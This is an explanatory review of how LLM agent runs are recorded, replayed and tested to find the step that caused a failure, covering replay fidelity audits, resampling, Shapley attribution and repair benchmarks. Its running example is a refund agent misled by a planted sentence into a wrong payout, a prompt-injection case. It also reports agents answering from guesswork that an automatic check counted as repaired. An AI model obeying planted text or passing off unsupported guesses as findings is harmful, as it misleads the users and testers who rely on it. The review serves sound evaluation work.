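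One experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark of simulated tasks, and made its tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program replaced the language model. It always chose the correct next action and retried when a tool failed, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. The experiment took snapshots at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The five copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases, but differently from the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

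The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. A seed determines the whole sequence, and the program uses the next number each time it decides whether a tool call fails. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.71, 0.48 and a call fails whenever the number is below 0.05. The original run uses the first two numbers before the snapshot and continues with 0.71 and 0.48, so its next two calls succeed. A restored copy starts the sequence over with 0.62 and 0.03, so its second call fails. Every other copy fails at the same call, so comparing the copies doesn't reveal the error.

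Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 cases matched the original run. Re-executing the recorded actions from the beginning also worked in all 24, because the earlier steps used up the same random numbers again. Re-execution takes longer than restoring a snapshot, but it can recover state that nobody thought to save.

The final scores matched in all of these comparisons because the fixed program kept retrying until it succeeded. A tester who compared only the scores would have found perfect fidelity. A language model might respond to an extra failed call by trying something else, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

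Another fault appeared in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. When saved database files were copied back into place, AppWorld kept using the databases already in memory and raised no error. Only a comparison of the restored data with the snapshot revealed the fault.

### The AppWorld audit

Liu and Lu (2026) examined AppWorld more closely in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They tried to reproduce all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o-based agent. They re-executed the code the agent had written and never called a model.

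They re-executed each run in two ways. One used the settings they could reconstruct from the archive, including a random seed. The other used the same settings but also reset the random generator to that seed before each of the agent's interactions with the apps. They did each version twice, each time in a fresh process, for a total of 284 attempts. They accepted a run only if both attempts matched the original in printed text, changes to 12 databases, and the benchmark's verdict and test counts.

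With the rebuilt settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. With the generator reset each time, 68 passed. This looks like a large difference in how well the two methods restore a run, but most of it disappears when the comparison leaves out the printed text:

| What had to match | Rebuilt settings | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
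| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap falls from 26 runs to 4 and then to zero. One long run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown under either method.

Most of the rejected runs had printed a login token. AppWorld gives each token a randomly chosen expiry time, so a different random number changes the printed text. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under both methods. Of the 30 runs with more logins, 27 passed with the generator reset, but only one passed with the rebuilt settings.

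The printed text still matters, because a live agent reads it and may act on it. Liu and Lu re-executed fixed code, which continued regardless of what appeared on the screen. The remaining gap of four was also real. In those runs, the phone app's database contained different rows, including different password-reset codes, although the printed text and the verdict matched.

Saving the databases after the benchmark's grader ran would also have reduced Liu and Lu's accepted runs from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. The grader changed which database the export program read from, so the comparison would have used the wrong data even though the original data was intact. Reading from the original database corrected this in all ten runs that had dropped out of the 68.

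### The login token that still worked

A match at the end of a replay may not be enough to show that the replay was faithful. In one accepted run, the agent's code logged in 20 times but printed only the first token. Every login produced the same token in the original run and in the replay that kept resetting the generator, but the replay with the rebuilt settings produced 20 different tokens. Both replays passed every check because the later tokens were never printed and left no difference in the databases.

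Liu and Lu then added a few commands to both replays to log out with the latest token and try to use the first token to read data and add to a playlist. In the replay with a single token, the first token was also the latest, so logging out cancelled it and AppWorld refused both requests. In the replay with 20 tokens, the first token remained valid, and the playlist gained an entry.

To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu changed only the latest token. When they made it the same as the first in both replays, AppWorld rejected the requests in both. When they made it different, AppWorld accepted the requests in both, although only one of the two planned repetitions of this test finished. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside the databases, so comparing the databases could not reveal the problem. Comparing every request sent during the run might have caught it, because the tokens in those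 requests already differed, but Liu and Lu did not test this.

They also used the same command to request a password-reset code in both replays. The replies looked the same, but the databases held different codes because the random generators were at different positions. Setting the generators to the same position removed the difference. The difference in codes matters less than the token case, since either code could be valid.

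If a tester resumed a live agent from the replay with 20 tokens while debugging, an action might succeed that would have failed in the original run. The tester might then wrongly credit the success to a change in the agent's prompt.

The audit covers only runs from a single agent set-up on one old version of AppWorld (0.1.0), so its figures are not estimates for other systems. The token case is a single run, chosen to explain a mechanism. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and found no differences in anything they checked.

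### What a fidelity score has to name

A fidelity score depends on the list of things compared. For $n$ replayed runs and a list $L$, one can write the score as

$$F_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j \in L} \mathbf{1}\!\left[x_{ij} = \hat{x}_{ij}\right],$$

where $x_{ij}$ is item $j$ in original run $i$ and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the same item in the replay. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, so a run counts only if every item on the list matches. Adding an item can lower the score but never raise it. For Liu and Lu's replays with rebuilt settings, $F_L$ is 0.99 for the verdict alone, 0.93 with the database changes and 0.59 with the printed text as well, counting the unfinished run as a mismatch. These scores all describe the same replays.

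What must be recorded and restored depends on what the tester wants to do. To test a repaired refund tool, the tester may need only to reproduce the arguments the model sent to it. To let the agent decide again, the tester has to restore everything the agent can read and everything its later actions may depend on, including logins it has not yet used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with an unedited original run before drawing any conclusion about causes. If exact repetition is impossible, they would compare how often each outcome occurs, allowing a difference set in advance by the tester.

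A useful report on the refund agent might therefore state that the messages, order records and stored memory matched the original run just before the decision, that the clock showed the original time, and that a simulated payment service replaced the real one. Login tokens are missing from this list, so a reader could see that nobody had checked them.

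## How is the step that caused a failure found?

To find the step that caused a failure, a tester restores the state before each step, samples many continuations from it and counts how many fail. The counts show how the chance of failure changed during the run.

Let $p_k$ be the share of continuations that fail when the agent decides afresh from step $k$ onward and all earlier steps stay as recorded. Suppose a developer collects 100 continuations from each step of the refund run and gets these counts:

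| The agent decides afresh from | Recorded steps kept | Wrong refunds in 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The order lookup | None | 30 |
| The decision to refund | The lookup | 30 |
| The refund call | The lookup and the decision | 100 |
| The confirmation | Everything before it | 100 |

Keeping the recorded lookup leaves the chance of a refund at 30%. Keeping the recorded decision as well raises it to 100%, so the refund became certain at the decision. The developer can't tell from these counts why the agent decided that way, and has to change parts of the context, such as the planted sentence, to find out.

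Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting an agent's history while leaving the error's effects in its environment. If the developer rewrites the conversation so that the agent refused a payment, but the database still shows that payment, the agent faces a situation that no real run would produce.

In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank this kind of experiment as stronger evidence than scores that estimate how promising each step looked or records of which information fed into which answer. Such experiments are still uncommon. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models sort 41 papers on agent failures, one model found a single paper whose method restores a working state partway through a run and continues the same agent, and the other found three.

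### Causal Agent Replay and the latest-step rule

Each of the five interventions in Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, suits a different question about the refund:

| Intervention | Example | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | Let the agent decide again | Whether the same agent might have refused |
| Force an action | Make the agent refuse | Whether it would have refunded later anyway |
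| Replace an observation | Return an order record that rules out a refund | Whether the record swayed the decision |
| Edit the history | Delete the planted sentence | Whether the sentence swayed the decision |
| Change the policy | Let another model take over | Whether another model would also refund |

To find the responsible step, the tool uses only resampling. The recorded run failed, so the effect of resampling at step $k$ is the drop in the failure rate from 1:

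$$E_k = 1 - p_k.$$

In the refund run, the effects are 0.70 for the lookup, 0.70 for the decision and 0 for the two later steps. The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, even though the lookup was correct. This is because the agent makes every later choice again after a step is resampled, so resampling the lookup also resamples the decision. Shah points out that the size of an effect therefore cannot show which step caused the failure.

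He solves this by taking the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this step the point of commitment, the last point where deciding again could still prevent the failure. In the refund run, that step is the decision.

The step selected can depend on how many continuations the tester collects. Suppose that after deciding to refund, the agent changes its mind at the refund call in 5 of 100 runs. The 95% interval for the call's effect is then about 2% to 11%, which excludes zero. The rule therefore selects the call, even though the decision raised the chance of a refund from 30% to 95%. With only five continuations, the tester would probably see no change of mind at the call and would select the decision. Requiring a minimum effect size, or looking for the step where $p_k$ rises most, may be better.

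### Sharing the blame between two steps

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the agent sends a wrong refund only if it misreads the order at step 0 and skips the policy check at step 1. Whenever it redoes either step, it gets that step wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. In the recorded run, it got both wrong.

Resampling from step 0 redraws both steps, so the failure rate falls to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ and the effect is 0.91. Resampling from step 1 keeps the misread order, so the failure rate falls only to 0.3 and the effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 reduction from redrawing the whole run, because the effect at step 0 already includes the benefit of redrawing step 1. The latest-step rule would select only step 1, although both mistakes were equally necessary for the failure.

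Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others:

$$v(\varnothing)=0.09,\qquad v(\{0\})=v(\{1\})=0.30,\qquad v(\{0,1\})=1.$$

Start with no steps held and put the recorded actions back one at a time. If step 0 goes back first, it raises the chance of failure by 0.21, and step 1 then raises it by another 0.70. In the opposite order, step 1 adds 0.21 and step 0 adds 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

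$$\phi_0=\phi_1=\frac{0.21+0.70}{2}=0.455.$$

The two values add up to 0.91, which is the whole effect. Shah's program estimates them by sampling orders at random and running continuations for each set. In a test with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, it gave 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, for a total of 0.909. The program makes a new estimate of $v(S)$ each time the value is used. Reusing an earlier estimate would take less computation but would make the results look more certain than they are.

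Shah reports only two checks of accuracy, this test and a simpler one with a single decisive step. Both use small synthetic models with known answers. The tests show that the estimators work on the cases they were designed for, but their accuracy at finding the right step in a real agent's run is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah does not report how often a restored step reproduces the recorded action, although the tool can report it.

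Shapley values can also give odd results when one step merely carries out another. In the refund run, putting back either the recorded decision or the recorded refund call is enough to move the money. Each therefore adds 0.70 if it goes back first and nothing if it goes back second, so each gets 0.35. Half of the blame falls on the call, even though Shah himself says blaming the call is a mistake. This happens because the calculation includes runs in which the agent decides to refuse but the refund call goes out anyway, which the agent would hardly ever do by itself. A tester could merge the two steps before dividing the blame, but could then no longer tell them apart.

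### Putting a better action in its place

Resampling uses only actions that the agent might have chosen. Several other methods replace the recorded action with a better one and check whether the run then succeeds. They can find a repair that the agent would rarely have found on its own. But a successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced step was at fault. If a tester adds "this customer is not eligible" to the result of the order lookup, the agent may well refuse the refund, even though the original lookup was correct.

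*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the earliest action whose correction is enough to turn a failed run into a success. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to one step at a time, and the system reruns everything after that step. The correction should not reveal the whole solution. The search stops at the first correction that leads to success.

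In the example with two mistakes, this search would select step 0, because reading the order correctly prevents the refund. Shah's rule selects step 1. The results differ because the search finds the first chance to rescue the run, while Shah's rule finds the last. A developer who wants to stop errors early may prefer the search, while one placing a final safety check may prefer Shah's rule.

The published algorithm tries each correction only once, so its result can depend on chance. Even if correcting the refund agent's lookup makes no difference, the agent decides again after the correction and refuses 70 times in 100. The search would then usually stop at the lookup and wrongly identify it as the cause.

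Zhang and colleagues also start from successful runs. They corrupt one action, rerun the rest, and label the corrupted step as the cause if the run now fails. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems. The team used these to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that identifies the responsible step from a log without replaying anything. In one example, a group of agents gave the wrong sales region because a web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2. AgenTracer-8B identified step 2, while a model of the same size without this training picked a code error at step 6. However, AgenTracer-8B found the labelled step in only about 21% of the hand-built cases in the Who&When benchmark.

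### Testing a suspected cause

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected causes of failure in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others. A language model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, because a system that changes its plan may make a different mistake in each attempt. For each attempt, the model picks a suspected step and writes a change to the plan or to one of the orchestrator's instructions. The system then runs three times from a checkpoint just before that step, with the change applied.

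Ma and colleagues sort the results as follows:

- The suspicion is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed.
- It is partially validated if fewer succeed, but in at least two runs the agents follow the new instruction and get more than 20% further through the task's milestones.
- It is refuted if the agents follow the instruction in at least two runs without making that much progress.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

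In a refuted case, the language model's hypothesis was that a web agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When the orchestrator told the agent to open the file, the agent did so and the task still failed. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction was to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the web agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, changes to the orchestrator's messages could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

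Across 234 attempts at web research tasks with the older model GPT-4o, the tests validated 49 suspicions, partially validated 16, refuted 46 and were inconclusive on the other 123. The changed runs succeeded between 17.6% and 27.5% of the time on these tasks and 49% of the time on a set of maths problems.

Two successes out of three may still be luck. An agent that succeeds in 30% of reruns without any change would succeed in at least two out of three about 22% of the time. A placebo, which puts the original action back and continues in the same way, can show how often this happens.

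Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each repair the same run. They conclude that naming a single responsible step or agent often makes little sense, and they measure their method by how many runs it repairs.

The method in *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a likely error, then replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis. If the run changes from failure to success, the method uses that as evidence when it makes its final choice of the step that caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the patch as a repair message that the method adds to the recorded conversation before rerunning the agent at temperature 0. They note that *REFLECT* doesn't explain how the method restores the earlier state or measure how closely the restored run matches the original.

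### CausalFlow's responsibility score

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step except the final answer instead of starting with a suspect. A language model writes three small corrections for each step. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\in\{1,2,3\}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k \text{ at step } i\right].$$

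The score is 1 if any of the three corrections makes the run succeed and 0 otherwise. If several work, the system keeps the one that changes the fewest words. Developers could then use the original step and its correction as a pair to train a model.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the system judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
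| GSM8K, school maths | 330 | 52.4% | A language model predicted it |
| MBPP, short programs | 488 | 41.2% | It ran the program |
| SealQA Hard, web questions | 146 | 21.9% | A language model predicted it |
| MedBrowseComp, medical web questions | 335 | 44.5% | A language model predicted it |

The system therefore ran the corrected version on only one of the four benchmarks. For 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model judged what would have happened. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web benchmarks and, excluding unclear cases, agreed with 90.9% and 86.2% of the judgements. The paper also lists 523 successes and 488 failures for MBPP, which add up to more than the 947 tasks it reports.

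Bonagiri and colleagues compared their method, CausalFlow, with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. CausalFlow repaired a larger share of failures on three benchmarks, but Self-Refine repaired 80.3% on MBPP, with larger rewrites. CausalFlow had an advantage in this comparison because the model that wrote its corrections was given the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When the model was not given the answer, the share of corrections that worked on SealQA Hard fell from 62.6% to 41.4%.

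CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 75.0% to 88.1%, but this only recovered the accuracy lost because CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps. An agent that answered freely and received no repairs also scored 88.1%.

When an agent makes its later decisions at random, taking the best of three attempts makes a tester likely to blame a step that didn't cause the failure. If the refund agent refuses in 70% of fresh runs, at least one of three runs would end in refusal with probability $1-0.3^3=0.973$ even after a useless correction to the lookup, so the lookup would almost always get a score of 1. A tester could avoid this by comparing the success rate after the correction with the rate after a rerun without it.

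### Would this particular run have ended differently?

Resampling draws new random numbers, so it shows how often runs from a given point fail. Developers usually need that rate to prevent future failures. A customer who lost money may want to know only whether their own case would have gone differently without the mistake, if everything else, including chance, had stayed the same.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out in 30 of 100 runs with the planted sentence and in 20 of 100 without it. If removing the sentence never causes a wrong refund, then 20 of the 30 would have happened anyway, and the sentence made the difference in the other 10. But the 20 refunds without the sentence could instead all occur in runs that would have ended well with it, in which case the sentence made the difference in all 30. Both possibilities produce the same counts, so collecting more continuations cannot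 show which is correct.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) studies this problem in medicine, where someone may ask whether a patient who died would have survived under a different treatment. One works out which random values in a causal model could have produced the actual outcome, changes the treatment, and runs the model forward with those values. When there are two possible outcomes, assuming that a change can push the outcome in only one direction gives a definite answer, but data cannot test this assumption.

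The problem is harder when there are more than two possible actions. Here is an example with Oberst and Sontag's numbers, relabelled for the refund agent:

| Action | Probability in the original run | Probability after an edit to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the case to a person | 0.25 | 0 |
| Refund | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A program can choose an action by assigning each action part of the range from 0 to 1 and drawing a random number in that range. With the actions in the order above, a refund in the original run means the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. After the edit, that part of the range is assigned to "ask for a receipt", so the agent would have done that instead. If the program lists "refuse" before "ask for a receipt", the same number leads to a refusal. The order therefore changes what the agent would have done in this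 run, even though each action has the same probability under either order.

Oberst and Sontag propose a different way to make the choice, called Gumbel-max:

$$a=\arg\max_i\left(\log p_i+g_i\right).$$

The program draws a separate random number $g_i$ for each action $i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds $g_i$ to $\log p_i$ and takes the action with the highest total, which selects each action with its correct probability $p_i$. For a counterfactual, the tester keeps random numbers that produce the original choice under the original probabilities, and changes only the probabilities. Another action can replace the original one only if the ratio of its new probability to its old one is larger than the same ratio for the original action. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability.

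In the example, the probability of a refund stays the same, the probability of asking for a receipt falls, and the probability of a refusal grows by a factor of 2.5. The agent therefore never switches to asking for a receipt. It still refunds with a probability of about 77% and refuses with a probability of about 23%. This answer is more sensible than the other two, but it still rests on an assumption about how chance works.

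Testers of language models have an advantage over doctors because they can save the random numbers the model draws, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* proposes. But the result of an edited run still depends on how the program turns those numbers into words. Each number is also tied to a position in the text, so one extra word in the edited run can pair every later number with a different word.

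The environment has the same problem. Even if the tester restores its position in its sequence of random numbers, one extra tool call in the edited run makes every later call use a different number than in the original run.

### How many continuations are enough?

Ma and colleagues ran each change three times, and Bonagiri and colleagues tried three corrections per step. Counts this small leave a lot of uncertainty. Shah calculates a Wilson interval, a range of failure rates that are reasonably consistent with the count. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ continuations fails, the 95% interval is

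$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

| Continuations | Interval if none fails | Interval if 40% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% to 43% | 12% to 77% |
| 20 | 0% to 16% | 22% to 61% |
| 100 | 0% to 4% | 31% to 50% |

Five continuations without a refund are consistent with an agent that refunds 40% of the time. Comparing two steps is also difficult. Suppose two of five continuations from the decision end in a refund, and all five from the refund call do. This is weak evidence that the steps have different failure rates, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six if the rates were the same.

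A tester needs fewer continuations to detect a large effect than a small one. To detect a drop in the refund rate from 30% to 20% four times out of five, a tester needs nearly 300 continuations with the change and the same number without it.

The cost also rises quickly with the length of the run, because a continuation from an early step has to repeat almost the whole task. Testing every step of an $n$-step run with $K$ continuations each takes about

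$$K\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

agent steps, if the continuations are as long as the original. For the four-step refund run and 100 continuations, this is 1,000 steps. For a 50-step run, it is 127,500. Exact Shapley values would require a failure rate for every possible set of held steps, which is 16 sets for the refund run but more than $10^{15}$ for a run of 50 steps. Shah's program therefore samples a limited number of orders and stops when it reaches a set budget.

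The costs can still be modest for short tasks. The main CausalFlow experiments cost about $85 in model calls, or roughly 15 cents per repaired run, although most of those repairs relied on a predicted outcome instead of a full rerun.

A tester who wants only the latest step at which the run could still be rescued can use binary search. The tester continues the run several times from its middle step. If any continuation succeeds, the step they want is there or later. If all of them fail, it is probably earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half each time takes about six tests for a 50-step run, instead of 50. The search can go wrong when a rescue from the middle is possible but rare, because the tester may see no successes and discard the half that contains the step.

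## How can a causal verdict be checked?

Two methods can attribute the same failed run to different steps, so a verdict needs an independent check. A tester can compare the verdict with the judgement of people who have studied the run. The tester can also change the step identified as the cause and see whether the agent then succeeds, but either check can make a poor method look good.

### Comparing a verdict with expert labels

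The low accuracy that Shah cites for reading logs comes from Who&When, the best-known set of expert labels. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced these labels for 184 runs in which systems of cooperating agents failed to answer real-world questions. A program assembled 126 of the 127 systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

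Zhang and colleagues use the same definition as AgenTracer, in which the decisive mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run. Three experts identified these mistakes by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. They did not rerun the agents with the mistake corrected. The work took about 84 hours in total. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those in discussion.

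The team then used GPT-4o in three ways to find the responsible agent and step. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the question. On the short runs, a random guess finds the step 19.1% of the time, and all three methods did worse than that when they lacked the correct answer.

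Newer methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method that found the right step in 55.2% of the short runs, up from a previous best of 51.6%. In the hand-built system's runs, the method found it 29.3% of the time, tying with two other methods. Naming the right agent is easier. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's runs but the right step in only 6.9%. A high score for naming agents is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the mistake.

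### When experts disagree

A method can disagree with the label and still have found a step worth fixing. Luan and colleagues had three people independently label each of their 536 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of the runs, but only 39.2% of the runs had agreement on both the step and every description of what had gone wrong. A fourth person then reviewed the evidence and decided the final label, which differed in some respect from all three earlier labels in 100 runs.

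One solution is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, whose builders insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run now fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each labeled with the agent, step and type of error. But *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the runs with only one agent because methods already find nearly all the errors in them.

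Chance can also affect labels made this way. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 failed at least once. If an agent is this unreliable, a run with a planted error may fail for an unrelated reason. Reruns without the error would show how often that happens.

### Always naming the last step

A method can also match the labels without using any information about what happened in the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a simple method that always names the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, it matched the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. No other method they tried on these runs did better.

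The reason is how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs. The agents worked for a simulated airline or shop, and the final state of a database determined success. For each failed run, a program looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. A refund on the wrong order could be such a change. But in most of the failed runs the agent had given up, for example by handing the customer over to a human, and the correct actions would still have worked at that point. Since these runs had no such change to label, Naagarajan and Streif put the label where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

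In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). On failures with such a step, naming the last step as decisive was about as accurate as guessing at random. The share of failures with a confirmed step depended heavily on the task, ranging from 2.3% for one agent on the shop tasks to 36.4% for the same agent on the airline tasks.

Canale and Soulis cite 67% to 96% as a result for existing test suites, but it applies only to the three sets that Naagarajan and Streif built and labelled themselves. On Who&When, a method that always names the last step is right in 12% of the hand-built system's runs, and one that always names the first step is right in 16% of the short runs.

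Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule from every reported score:

$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best fixed position}.$$

The fixed positions are the first, middle and last steps. The best original result on the hand-built system, 8.8%, has a negative $L$, so always naming the last step would have scored higher. The 2026 results of 29.3% and 55.2% are about 17 and 39 points above the best fixed position, so those methods must be getting useful information from the logs.

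A language model may also score badly because it applies a different definition of "decisive" from the one used to label the runs. One model found the labelled step in 41% of the airline runs in one set. Its accuracy on the same runs rose to 85% when the instructions explained that giving up counts as the decisive step, so most of its earlier errors came from the difference in definitions.

### Would a second attempt have worked anyway?

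A tester can check a verdict without labels by changing the blamed step and running the agent again. Success suggests that the verdict was useful, although an agent that chooses its actions partly at random may succeed on a second attempt whatever the tester changes.

Luan and colleagues used SymTrace, their system for recording and replaying runs, to compare six ways of repairing the same 536 failures. Three methods restarted the task and had up to three attempts. The other three restored the run up to a chosen step, gave the agent an instruction there, and had one attempt.

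| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Restore the last step and ask the agent to re-check it | 1 | 1.31% |
| Restore a random step and ask the agent to re-check it | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restore a suspicious step and describe what looks wrong | 1 | 20.15% |

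Starting again without guidance repaired 37 failures, while reflection repaired 23, so there is no sign that reflection added anything.

The last method looks for visible symptoms, such as an agent repeating itself or carrying on after an unresolved error. Fixed rules flag a step, and if a language model confirms the flag, the agent receives a description of the problem. This method did far better than the others, but it both chooses the step more carefully and gives more specific advice than the random-step method. Luan and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. A tester could separate them by giving the general instruction at the suspicious step.

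A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages they retrieved did not contain the weather records. After reflecting or hearing from the critic, the agents replied that they could not determine the answer. In an unguided rerun, they answered 30.00% and said they were relying on general historical patterns. The answer was correct, so the automatic check counted the run as repaired.

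For a restored run to show the effect of a change, everything before the change must match the original. Luan and colleagues list four conditions for this:

- The task, starting state, program and settings stay the same.
- Given the same state and inputs, the program around the models always does the same thing.
- The recording contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
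- The replay returns a recorded result only when the new request matches the recorded one in position and content.

SymTrace's own comparison may not always have met these conditions. SymTrace can return a recorded reply such as "order cancelled" to the agents, but this doesn't cancel the order on a live website. The comparison included all 536 failures without checking which ones depended on such changes to a live site. In one replay, Wikipedia also refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

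### Subtracting a placebo

The ReplayRCA benchmark scores a diagnosis by how much it improves the agent's chance of success. Canale and Soulis run it in OpsWorld, their simulated retail back office, where the agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated refund policy, another customer with the same name, or a product code readable only in an image. A program rather than a language model checks the final state exactly, and refunds must be correct to the cent.

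The team selected failures that were likely to recur. Four small models made all but two of the 792 first attempts, and the other two came from a fifth model that the team abandoned. Of the 792 attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure, and the same model tried each of those tasks twice more. The team kept a run if the model failed at least one of the two retries, which left 78. They then restarted each run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, with that action reinserted, and kept the run if at most one restart succeeded. This left 62 failures, with an average length of 66 steps.

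The diagnosing model receives the whole run and is told that the run failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The system restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue by itself. The system also removes any free text that explains the action, because the diagnosing model could otherwise use it to guide the agent.

Each diagnosis has its own placebo, in which the agent's original action goes back in at the same step. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. Each side has five continuations, so the score in percentage points is

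$$\text{causal repair}=100\times\frac{n_{\text{replacement}}-n_{\text{placebo}}}{5},$$

where each $n$ is the number of continuations that succeed. If four of five continuations succeed with the replacement and one of five succeeds with the placebo, the score is +60 percentage points.

The refund agent shows what this subtraction removes and what it leaves in. The agent pays out wrongly in 30 of 100 runs after a normal order lookup, and always pays once it has decided to:

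| Change to the failed run | Success with the change | Success with the placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lookup with an equivalent one | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Replace the decision to refund with a refusal | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Let the agent make the decision again | 70% | 0% | +70 |

In the first row, the placebo removes all the credit for a useless change to the lookup. A weakness remains in the last row, where the score is +70 even though the tester told the agent nothing and only let it decide again. The placebo puts the bad decision back, so it accounts for luck after the chosen step but not for luck at that step.

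Selecting repeatable failures reduces this problem but does not remove it. An agent that fails 30% of the time would fail at least one of two further attempts about half the time ($1-0.7^2=0.51$). A second control, in which the agent chooses its own action again at the same step, would show how much of a repair comes from the diagnosis.

### How well did models repair the failures?

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The benchmark, with its 62 failures, is too small to rank the models. The team estimates that detecting a true 10-point difference between two of the leading models would take about 84 failures. The four Claude models also ran below their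 highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4.

No model repaired five of the failures in any continuation. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, which one action may be unable to correct.

As a control, the team chose steps at random and put the agent's own action back. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Subtracting the placebo gave a score of −0.6, close to the zero expected when both halves of the comparison use the same action. This confirms that the scoring procedure does not itself create an effect, but it does not measure how well a random repair would do.

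Canale and Soulis describe the 27.7% as the recovery that the placebo removes from every score. But in their results, the correction for the 13 models is smaller, between about 2 and 12 points, because the agent recovered less often from the steps those models chose. The correction still changed the ranking, moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth, with an uncorrected success rate of 53.2%, to ninth.

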